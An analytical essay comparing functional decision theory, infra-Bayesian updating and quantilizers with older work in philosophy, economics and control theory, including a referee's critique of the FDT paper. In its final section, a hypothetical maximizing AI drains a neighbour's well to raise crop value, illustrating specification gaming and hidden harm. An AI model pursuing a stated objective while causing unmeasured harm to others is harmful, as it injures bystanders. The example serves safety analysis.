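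where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, *u* is utility, and *ic* is her initial degree of confidence. The colon leaves open how the strategy bears on the world. If it stands for evidence, Greene says, she refuses to smoke in the lesion case. If it stands for causation, she smokes, but her choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the calendar.

Suppose an almost perfect predictor makes the prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. Let *p* be the probability, before any evidence, that the agent is choosing her strategy earlier than that. If she is, a one-box strategy gains her $999,000. If she isn't, it loses her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if

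999,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*),

or *p* > 0.001. It is hard to say what *p* should be for someone with no evidence whatsoever, and one can lower it by moving the prediction to an earlier date. An FDT agent takes one box whatever *p* is, because her theory doesn't ask when the prediction took place.

Wolfgang Spohn had worked on decision theory since the 1970s. His 2012 paper "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" argued that causal decision theorists should take one box without giving up their theory. His agent's causal model includes her own beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of what she does. The predictor bases the prediction on these same causes, so the agent can treat a full box as an effect of the state of mind that leads her to one-box. Spohn treats Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle similarly, in which a person can earn a fortune by intending tonight to drink something unpleasant tomorrow,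 whether or not she goes through with it. Spohn's argument depends on a causal path from the agent's state of mind to the prediction. FDT doesn't, so the two theories would recommend different choices if the predictor were a machine that happened to compute the same function as the agent but had no causal connection to her.

A less likely author was Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 that von Korff wanted to take one box and also to smoke, and had looked for a rule that recommended both. He arrived at the rule that one should now plan all one's future decisions so as to maximize expected utility as it stands now, and then stick to the plan. He saw that this had odd consequences. Imagine a traveller in ancient Greece who each day meets either a beggar or a god. The god gives her a gold coin only if she would have given a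 beggar a penny. If the two are equally common, and the coin is worth 1,000 pennies, a generous traveller averages

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5

pennies a day, so she should pay the beggar even though he will never repay her. An FDT agent pays him for the same reason. But von Korff's plan starts from the present, and like McClennen's resolve it gives no reason to take one box if the prediction came before the plan. Easwaran also noticed that two followers of the rule will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if each takes it for granted that followers reach the same choice. FDT builds that assumption in for exact twins.

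### Who had read whom

Fisher's debt to Gauthier is explicit. McClennen's case is less simple, because he first published on resolute choice in 1985, a year before Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. His chapter appeared in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, an anthology that also included a chapter by Gauthier on constrained maximization. By 1988 McClennen was citing specific pages of Gauthier's book. The two theories developed alongside each other and should not be counted as separate discoveries.

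Yudkowsky knew the same anthology. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presented FDT's direct predecessor, in which the agent represents herself as one of several correlated computations. Its reference list has no entry for Gauthier, but it includes Drescher's book and McClennen's 1985 chapter, which Yudkowsky discusses at length. In 2009, around the time of his forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he had also recommended the anthology to a reader as an introduction to the subject. The anthology contained a short version of Gauthier's argument, though Yudkowsky may have skipped that chapter, and he may have had his own idea before he opened the book. But he had read McClennen closely by 2010, and resolute choice is closely related to constrained maximization.

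Yudkowsky didn't claim to have discovered the part of the idea he shares with Gauthier. In the forum's discussions that year, he said that people had been talking about dispositions and precommitments since Newcomb's problem first appeared. He thought the new part was the treatment of logical uncertainty, in which the agent reasons about the unknown output of her own computation by altering a causal graph.

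Forum members also had several chances to learn about the older work. In 2009 a reader brought up Fisher's paper, which had taken him about fifteen minutes to find. After a quick look, Yudkowsky replied that Fisher was working in the right direction but wasn't quite there, and raised the objection about predictions made before the agent's birth. In August 2010 the post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* noted that Gauthier defended the same position in academic philosophy, and presented Parfit's arguments against it.

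The 2017 FDT paper names Gauthier in a sentence that also lists Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Drescher and Yudkowsky's own earlier paper, but doesn't compare any of them with FDT. The list omits Fisher, whose theory Yudkowsky had discussed eight years earlier, and McClennen, whom he had discussed at length in 2010. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier as sources of related ideas, and add that FDT developed through largely unpublished dialogue among several collaborators. Citations alone therefore can't show who got which ideas from whom. Greene's chapter makes the comparison that Levinstein and Soares left out, and he thanks both of them for comments on it.

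### The referee's report

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper after one round of revisions. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major changes, but they rejected it. By his account, a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clearly written, places itself properly in the literature and argues coherently. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had met only the first of these standards.

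Schwarz began with a confusion between two questions: what the agent would get if she took only box B, and what she would get if FDT recommended taking only box B. Suppose she can see that the box is empty. In the ordinary sense of the words, she would get nothing if she took only that box. But if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz found that the manuscript often answered the first question with the answer to the second. In a blackmail case the two questions are entirely separate. An FDT agent favors refusing to pay because of situations in which no blackmail arrives, and in those situations there is no demand for her to refuse.

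He also asked how one can suppose that a function returns something it doesn't. Mathematicians make false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The paper also didn't explain whether changing the output for one problem leaves the outputs for other problems unchanged. If those outputs change too, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

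Yudkowsky and Soares said they could borrow a representation theorem from the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz doubted this because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act, and that she performs the act under that supposition. He also objected to the claim that FDT agents "outperform" others. He argued that someone already facing a blackmailer does better by paying, and that FDT agents do better overall only if one also counts the blackmail they never receive. He saw no neutral standard by which they always win. He called the paper's criticisms of rival theories largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares treated several cases as agreed failures of those theories when their defenders dispute them, and ignored almost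 every detailed formulation of CDT.

Schwarz's fifth of six complaints was that Yudkowsky and Soares did not compare their theory with Fisher's work or *Morals by Agreement*. He gave this only three sentences, but it deserved more because it bears on his worry about impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents could exist, so this supposition is not impossible. Fisher and Gauthier rely on roughly the same supposition. A comparison would have obliged Yudkowsky and Soares to explain what they gained by having the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood instead.

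One of Schwarz's examples shows the difference. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children. Under Fisher's theory or Gauthier's, his own disposition has no effect on what his father did, and he can stay childless. Schwarz takes FDT's recommendation as a reason to reject the theory, though he says his disagreement with it was not a reason to reject the paper.

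He also denies that the journal turned the paper down because its authors were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thinks this paper could probably have appeared after a few more rounds of major revision. As a referee, he isn't neutral on this point, but his complaints are specific, and he would presumably have made most of them if a professor had written the paper. FDT still has little academic support. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a blogger's joke that the academic decision theorists who adopt FDT can be counted on one finger. Its author, who is "just barely" an academic decision theorist himself, offers to be added to the count.

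### How many arrivals were independent

There are nine theories here, including constrained maximization and FDT, but far fewer independent discoveries. Fisher was repairing Gauthier's theory. Dai said he was synthesizing ideas from the forum, with a few of his own. Gauthier and McClennen together count as one discovery. Meacham was a philosopher writing more than twenty years after *Morals by Agreement*, so treating his work as independent would require positive evidence. Drescher and von Korff are better candidates, since both came from outside philosophy. Spohn knew the philosophical debate well, but reached one-boxing through causal models that owe little to Gauthier. That makes perhaps four independent discoveries of the general idea, and Yudkowsky's may be a fifth. A 60% chance that Gauthier's idea reached FDT, directly or through McClennen, seems reasonable. With the invented figures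 used earlier, that gives the match between the two theories a Bayes factor of only 1.3.

Because of Newcomb's problem, even independent discoveries of the theory are weaker confirmation of it. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and by 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper had pointed out that agents who take both boxes can expect to end up poorer. A theorist who wants to take one box, and also to smoke in the lesion case, needs something that the predictor responds to and the lesion doesn't, which more or less leaves the agent's disposition, plan or computation. Von Korff set out to reach exactly these two verdicts. His success shows that the two puzzles together lead people towards policies, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would get there without them.

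Gauthier is more useful here because *Morals by Agreement* is mostly about people who bargain and then have to keep their agreements. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma with a twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so Gauthier's starting point is closer to Newcomb's problem than it looks. But people had the problem of keeping agreements long before anyone thought of Newcomb's problem, and Hume described his two farmers some 230 years before Nozick's paper.

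## Maxmin expected utility and infra-Bayesianism compared

Kosoy and Appel were more open about their starting point than Yudkowsky and Soares were, since they credited imprecise probability from the start. But they also needed a rule for revising a credal set when the agent learns something, and the history of that rule is less clear. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, four years after their theorem on maxmin expected utility.

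### The theorem of 1989

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if following maxmin expected utility. They describe an act by the lottery it gives a person in each possible state of the world. Each lottery has known odds, like a spin of a roulette wheel, so she can also mix two acts. An even mixture gives her, in each state, a fifty-fifty chance of one act's lottery or the other's.

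Four of the conditions are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory. The person can rank all acts consistently. If she prefers one act to another, mixing in a small enough chance of a third doesn't reverse her preference. An act that gives her something at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Finally, she prefers at least one act to another.

An example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 helps explain the other two conditions. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays a prize worth 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is a colour named in the bet. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

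No single probability for black fits both preferences. Someone who prefers red to black must give black a probability below 1/3. Black and yellow together have probability 2/3, so yellow must have more than 1/3. "Red or yellow" would then win more than 2/3 of the time, so she should prefer it to "black or yellow". With a credal set, she can instead let the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3.

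| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under maxmin expected utility she goes by the lowest chance, so her preferences are the same as most people's.

The independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out these preferences. If a person prefers one act to another, the axiom requires her to keep that preference when she mixes each with the same third act. In the urn, an even mixture of the bets on red and yellow guarantees her only a 1/6 chance of winning, while an even mixture of the bets on black and yellow guarantees 1/3. Mixing in the bet on yellow reverses her preference for red over black because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones.

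Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weakened the axiom to certainty independence, which applies only when the third act has the same result in every state. A guaranteed payment can't offset a shortage of black balls, so mixing it into both bets leaves red preferred to black.

Their last condition is uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two acts, she must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. The bet on black could have no chance of winning, and so could the bet on yellow. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever the split between black and yellow balls.

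The theorem is that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when there are a utility *u* and a credal set *C* such that she finds *f* at least as good as *g* if and only if

min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)] ≥ min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*g*)].

*C* is closed and convex, which means that it includes every average of its members, and the person's preferences determine it uniquely.

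The proof constructs *C* from those preferences. For acts whose result doesn't depend on the state, certainty independence amounts to ordinary independence, which gives the utility *u*. Gilboa and Schmeidler then assign every other act the utility of a state-independent act that the person finds equally good. Because of uncertainty aversion, the value of a mixture is never below the average of the values of its parts. It follows that for each act there is a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value, and every other act's expected utility is at least its own value. The proof builds *C* from these distributions, and the minimum expected utility of each act over *C* equals its original value.

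The theorem doesn't determine what *C* stands for. A person with good evidence that the urn holds thirty black balls may still dislike unclear odds and choose as if *C* were large. In that case *C* reflects her temperament as well as her information.

### Why updating each distribution separately fails

The 1989 theorem covers a single choice. Now suppose the agent wins automatically if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, someone tells her so, and she then bets on red or black.

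She can decide in advance what she will do. Her best plan is to bet on black, because she will then win with any black or yellow ball, which gives her a 2/3 chance whatever the urn contains. If she plans to bet on red, she is sure of only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

Then she hears "not yellow". The obvious way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its distributions separately. If black had probability *b*, the new probabilities are

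red: (1/3) / (1/3 + *b*)

black: *b* / (1/3 + *b*).

As *b* goes from 0 to 2/3, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she bets on red. She has dropped her plan even though she made it for exactly this news. If she could have foreseen this, she would have known from the start that she was sure of only 1/3, not 2/3.

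This violates dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when it is time to carry it out. An agent with a single distribution doesn't have this problem, as the grape grower's forecast showed. Yellow adds the same amount to both plans, so the bet that is better after the news also belongs to the better plan.

An agent with a credal set judges her whole plan by its worst case. After the news, the worst urn for a bet on black has no black balls. But that urn has sixty yellow balls, so before the news it was no worse for her plan than any other. When she updates each distribution separately, she still worries about that urn but no longer counts the yellow balls that would have made up for the missing black ones.

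### The infra-Bayesian repair

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of the utility she would have had in the excluded branch. Her belief is a set of pairs (*m*, *c*). Here *m* is a measure, which gives weights to states as a probability distribution does, except that the weights need not add up to 1, and *c* is a constant. She values an act *f* at

min over pairs of (Σ *m*(*s*) *f*(*s*) + *c*),

where *f*(*s*) is the utility of the act in state *s*. Before any news, each *m* can be an ordinary distribution and each *c* can be 0, which gives maxmin expected utility.

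When she learns that an event has happened, she changes each pair in two ways. She sets *m* to zero in every state where the event didn't happen, without scaling up the remaining weights, and she adds to *c* the expected utility of the states she has just excluded. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed this rule into what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of its kind. In the notation used here, their formula is

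(*m*, *c*) → (*m*L, *c* + *m*((1 − L)*g*)),

where L is 1 in states that fit the news and 0 in the others, and *g* is the utility of each state.

In the urn, take the pair in which black had probability *b*. After "not yellow", *m* gives 1/3 to red and *b* to black. Yellow would have brought her the prize, so *c* is the probability of yellow, 2/3 − *b*. The two bets are worth

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*) = 1 − *b*, which is at least 1/3

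black: *b* + (2/3 − *b*) = 2/3.

She bets on black, as she had planned. Each pair's total is the value of the whole plan under one of the original distributions, so after the news she must rank the bets as she ranked the plans.

She then renormalizes her belief so that an act worth 0 in every remaining state has the value 0 and an act worth 1 in every remaining state has the value 1. In this example the two acts already have those values. In other cases she subtracts one number from all her values and divides them by another, which doesn't change which act is best.

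The repair has the odd consequence that the agent's bet depends on what a ball that nobody drew would have paid. If a yellow ball had lost instead of winning, *c* would be 0, and she would bet on red after "not yellow", even though the urn and the news are the same. An FDT agent similarly takes into account situations she knows she isn't in. Someone who thinks that only what can still happen should matter will prefer to update separately, but must then accept that she can't keep to her best plan.

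The constants can also give the agent preferences that can't be represented by any credal set. Suppose a yellow ball pays 1/2. After "not yellow", she is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black, each worth 1/3 before she renormalizes. If what both bets pay is halved, the bet on red is worth 1/6, but the bet on black is still worth 1/3, because black and yellow now pay the same and their proportions don't matter. Halving the prizes is the same as mixing both bets with a guaranteed payment of nothing, and under certainty independence that can't break a tie. Her preferences after the news therefore violate a condition of the 1989 theorem, so no credal set represents them.

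### Worlds that the agent cannot model

Kosoy and Appel were trying to work out how an agent could learn about a world too complex for it to model, not to explain how people bet on urns. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that the true environment is on the list.

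Realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, is implausible for a machine in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that an exact description of the world would require far more computation than the agent has. The world may also contain other agents at least as complex as the agent itself. When none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian learner can become very confident in a false one.

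A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism can describe some features of the world and leave others open. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the example of a program that controls traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and both routes cross other traffic. The average number of trips is constant but unknown. How the trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights, in ways the program can't predict. A hypothesis therefore fixes the average number of trips but not how they divide.

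For any setting of the lights, the worst case is that everyone takes the road with the longer wait. In Kosoy's model, the program can guard against this by giving both roads the same lights, because the total wait then doesn't depend on which road each person takes. It still has to learn how long the lights should stay green, which depends on the averages.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses hypotheses that contain no probabilities. Each hypothesis gives a set of allowed outcomes, much as the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now but don't determine what its driver will do. The learner also predicts a set. It makes a mistake if the actual outcome is outside its prediction, or if its prediction includes something that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that the lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes over N rounds either stays bounded,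 grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

Kosoy also has a different reason for considering the worst case than Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived it from a person's preferences. When a reader asked why infra-Bayesianism didn't use the best case instead, Kosoy answered that she wanted guarantees. If the true environment fits one of the hypotheses, and the agent can learn that class of hypotheses, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. An agent that planned for the best case would have no such guarantee.

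An infra-Bayesian agent can still use probabilities where it has them. Suppose the grape grower thinks there is a 95% chance that her earlier estimates are right and a 5% chance that anything could happen, including a disaster that destroys the crop whether or not she has picked it. In the worst case she gets nothing from the 5%, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 76 = 72.2 and picking is worth 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, and she waits as before. If she had included the disaster without giving it a probability, both acts would be worth 0 and she would have no reason to prefer either. The older theory already covers this case, because the mixture is itself a credal set, of a kind that statisticians had long used to allow for contaminated data.

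Aryal and colleagues tested the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. Their agents repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky.

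When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that expected this both had a median regret of 9.6, where regret is how far an agent fell short of one that knew the true world. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected this.

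The experiment shows that the worst-case rule can protect an agent from a bad prior, but with a large downside. It doesn't test the problem infra-Bayesianism was built for, because the true world was always among the Bayesian agents' hypotheses.

### The rule of 1993

In a forum discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a participant said that no one working on imprecise probability had found a good update rule. Kosoy replied that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already contained the correct one. They treated a belief as an ordering of acts and didn't use measures with constants, but she considered the result equivalent. She said that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, the study of how agents learn from rewards. She also considered the consequences of this combination new, including the agents' FDT-like behaviour.

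*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) derives a person's preferences after she learns that an event has happened from her preferences beforehand. To compare two acts, she imagines that both would have had the same fixed result if the event hadn't happened, and asks which of these completed acts she preferred beforehand. In the urn example, suppose this fixed result is winning the prize. The bet on red then becomes "red or yellow", and the bet on black becomes "black or yellow". Ellsberg's subjects preferred "black or yellow", so after learning "not yellow" they would bet on black.

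The two rules agree because both count the utility of states that are no longer possible. Under any distribution, the value of a completed act is the expected utility of the states that are still possible plus the expected utility of those that aren't. An infra-Bayesian agent records the second amount as *c*, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's person recalculates it from her original preferences whenever she compares two acts.

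There is one difference in emphasis. Gilboa and Schmeidler described a family of rules, one for each result that could be used to complete the acts. An infra-Bayesian agent has to use the result its own plan would have had in the excluded branch, because otherwise it might not keep to the plan.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also found a simple description of one member of the family. If the person completes the acts with the best possible result, for an important class of preferences she behaves as if she had kept only the distributions that gave the news its highest probability. In the urn, this leaves the distribution in which all sixty uncertain balls are black. Red then has probability 1/3 and black 2/3, the same values the pairs gave. Someone who knew only the infra-Bayesian version of the rule might not have noticed this equivalence.

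### Walley, Epstein and Schneider, and robust control

Kosoy's account of what is new also has to hold up against work by people other than Gilboa and Schmeidler. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), a standard foundation for the field of imprecise probability, is built on lower previsions, the lowest expected values over a credal set. Aryal and colleagues cite it and argue that infra-Bayesianism isn't simply an application of credal sets, because it adds the constant.

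This difference affects what the agent does. Walley's updating rule finds the value *x* of an act *f* at which the lowest expectation of *f* − *x*, counting only the states that fit the news, is zero. For the urn, it gives 1/3 for red and 0 for black, the same values as updating each distribution separately. Walley's theory therefore contains the sets and the lowest expected values, but an agent who chose by its updated values would abandon her plan.

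In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider still updated each prior separately, but allowed only credal sets for which this is dynamically consistent. Such a set must be "rectangular", which means that any probability it allows for the news can be combined with any of the beliefs it allows after the news.

Ellsberg's set isn't rectangular. "Not yellow" can have any probability from 1/3 to 1, and given "not yellow", red can also have any probability from 1/3 to 1, but only some combinations of the two are consistent with thirty red balls. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to allow every combination, including one in which all the balls are red. Planning to bet on black then guarantees her nothing, while planning to bet on red still guarantees 1/3. She therefore plans to bet on red and keeps to that plan, but only by ignoring the number of red balls,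 which was the one thing she knew for certain about the urn. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep both that knowledge and the guarantee of 2/3.

The closest relative in control theory is the robust Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on its current state and action. In a robust one, each state and action has a set of possible distributions over what happens next, and the agent maximizes its expected reward under the worst of them. Garud Iyengar published one treatment in 2005, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published another.

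In these models, nature, meaning whatever determines the outcome, usually chooses from its set afresh at every step. That gives them the same independence between steps as Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets, so the agent can work backwards from the last step without later having a reason to abandon its plan. Robust control already combined credal sets with decisions over time, but it mostly lacked a way to learn the sets from experience. According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on learning in robust processes assumes that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real world stays within a fixed distance of that simulator.

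### A regret bound

Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions, and their agent learns from the robust process itself. It plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A possible actions. It doesn't know the credal sets, and nature may choose from them in any way it likes, even in response to what the agent did earlier. Let V be the highest expected reward per episode that an agent who knew the sets could guarantee. The regret is

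T × V − the expected total reward that the agent actually receives,

for whichever permitted behaviour of nature makes this largest. Appel and Kosoy prove that there is an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than

H × √(S³AT),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can see which state it is in. It also assumes that the real environment stays within the credal sets of some robust process with those states and actions. This is still a form of realizability, but a much weaker one, because the sets can leave a lot of the environment's behaviour unspecified. The bound also requires nature to have at least one permitted behaviour under which the expected remaining reward in an episode never exceeds 1, at any point and under any policy.

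The agent's average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves it. Tian and colleagues proved the best earlier bound in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games, which are mathematically equivalent to robust processes. Under that bound, halving the shortfall takes eight times as many episodes.

But Appel and Kosoy's bound depends more heavily on the number of states. If we adjust for the different assumptions about rewards and ignore constants and logarithmic factors, it is smaller than the other bound only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with ten states and four actions. Appel and Kosoy also say their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

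Regret here compares the agent's performance with the best it could guarantee, not the best it could have achieved in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose this measure because Tian and colleagues showed that, for some robust processes, regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The agent can still do better than the worst case under this weaker measure. If the environment also fits a more favourable hypothesis in the class, the bound applies to that hypothesis too, so on average the agent ends up doing about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

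The algorithm has two parts. The first predicts what will happen by imitating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction conflicts with it. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money if the market predicts too much reward. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so nobody can go on winning, and the market can't stay wrong or overoptimistic for long. The second part chooses actions that should either cause little regret or help the agent tell the hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy adapted it from a method that Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary probabilities.

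Learning credal sets isn't always feasible. In her thesis, Kosoy proved a regret bound that grows roughly as √N over N rounds for problems like the traffic lights, where each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the average outcome. She also showed that inequalities can be much harder to learn. In the limit of one family of examples with D dimensions, any algorithm's regret is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions that is N^0.9, so the agent hardly improves.

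Both the thesis and the paper with Appel use ordinary credal sets, without constants, so neither bound uses the update rule that matches the 1993 rule. Kosoy seems to have expected this. In the discussion where she credited Gilboa and Schmeidler, she also doubted that a good update rule was necessary and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice.

### What the authors knew, and what they added

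The technical papers cite the older work unevenly. Kosoy's thesis introduces credal sets with a two-urn version of Ellsberg's example. A footnote in the thesis gives "non-unique prior" as another name for a credal set and refers to a "classical paper", presumably Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper, which uses that term. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* cites a textbook on imprecise probability and recent research on robust processes, but it cites neither Gilboa and Schmeidler nor Epstein and Schneider.

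The omission does little harm in that paper, which doesn't use the update rule. It is more noticeable in the paper by Aryal and colleagues, who programmed the rule and credited it to Appel and Kosoy. They cite Walley, Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, but not the 1993 paper.

It isn't clear when Kosoy and Appel learned that Gilboa and Schmeidler had an equivalent rule. Kosoy mentions it in the same discussion as the bandit results that went into her thesis, so she knew by the time she had those results, but we can't tell from her comment whether she or Appel had read the 1993 paper when they worked out their own rule. The two versions look so different that Kosoy and Appel may well have found theirs independently.

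Even if they did, the match is only modest evidence that the rule is natural. Kosoy and Appel had already taken credal sets and worst-case choice from the older field, and they wanted dynamic consistency. Anyone who accepts all three has little choice of rule, because she must rank acts after the news by the value of the whole plan, including the branch the news excluded. A reader can confirm from the algebra that the rule is natural given these commitments, regardless of who found it first. Agreement between two groups that share the commitments doesn't show whether the commitments themselves are natural.

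Not citing the 1993 rule probably did the researchers little harm, since deriving it again takes only a few lines. It did more harm to readers, some of whom concluded that economists had left the problem unsolved. The learning results draw much less on Gilboa and Schmeidler, who didn't ask how an agent could discover the right credal set from experience. But Tian and colleagues had already proved a bound for an equivalent problem without using infra-Bayesianism, so this part of the theory also extends existing work, though it adds new theorems.

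## Quantilizers and KL-regularized control compared

An infra-Bayesian agent is cautious because its probabilities may be wrong, while a quantilizer is cautious because its utilities may be wrong. Developers now train language models with a KL penalty like Todorov's, which, like a quantilizer, keeps behavior close to a starting distribution. But the penalty and the quantilizer limit different quantities, and the difference matters most for rare actions.

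### The quantilizer's guarantee

Suppose a machine has to choose how to water a vineyard. It ranks plans by crop value, which doesn't count harm to other people. The base distribution is how often human growers choose each plan.

| Plan | Share of growers | Value of the crop | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water as usual | 60% | 70 | 0 |
| Water at night | 30% | 80 | 0 |
| Lay drip pipes | 9.9% | 90 | 0 |
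| Drain the neighbours' well | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

A maximizer drains the well. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the best tenth of the base distribution, ranked by crop value. Draining the well accounts for 0.1% of growers' choices and laying pipes for 9.9%, which together make exactly a tenth. The quantilizer chooses between them in their original proportions, so it lays pipes 99% of the time and drains the well 1%. If a plan fell across the cut-off, the quantilizer would keep only the part of its probability that fit within the top tenth.

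Let D(*a*) be the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer scales up the part it keeps by 1/q, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and drops the rest. For every action, therefore,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/q.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

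Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the harm is. MIRI's examples are 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%. In the vineyard, the growers cause an expected harm of 1 and the quantilizer causes 10, but the quantilizer also raises the average crop value from 75 to about 90. After subtracting the harm, the quantilizer's result is 80, compared with 74 for the growers and −900 for the maximizer. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would drain the well one time in ten and its result would be −9, so a smaller q isn't always better.

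Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the hidden cost fell on that action, the rule's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the base's. A rule that has the guarantee for every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(*a*)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under those caps by giving the best action its full allowance, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

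### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the hidden part is a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. He split the true value of an action into the stated utility and a hidden term, and assumed that the hidden term averages at least −*k* under the base distribution. If the hidden term is never positive, a quantilizer's true value is at least its expected stated utility minus *k*/q. In the vineyard example, this lower bound is 90.1 − 10, or about 80.

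But if an action can also have a hidden benefit of up to *c*, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)*c*/q. With q = 0.1 and *c* = 5, that is 45. Growers might do some harm that their other habits make up for, and a quantilizer could keep the harm while dropping those habits. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, Carey shows that the best guarantee comes from either copying the growers or maximizing, never from anything in between. If neither has a limit, only exact copying has a guarantee.

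MIRI acknowledged a related weakness when it announced the quantilizer. Ordinary actions may have very large consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out on average. For example, a person who sets off five minutes late may avoid one accident and cause another. The expected harm from ordinary behaviour is then already high, so a limit of ten times that harm offers little reassurance.

MIRI also said that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten separate decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This does little damage if each decision causes harm separately, because the total expected harm is still at most ten times the base's. It is dangerous if the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when a trading program's orders look ordinary one by one but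 together cause a crash. To keep the guarantee in such cases, the quantilizer has to rank whole sequences, which makes good ones harder to find.

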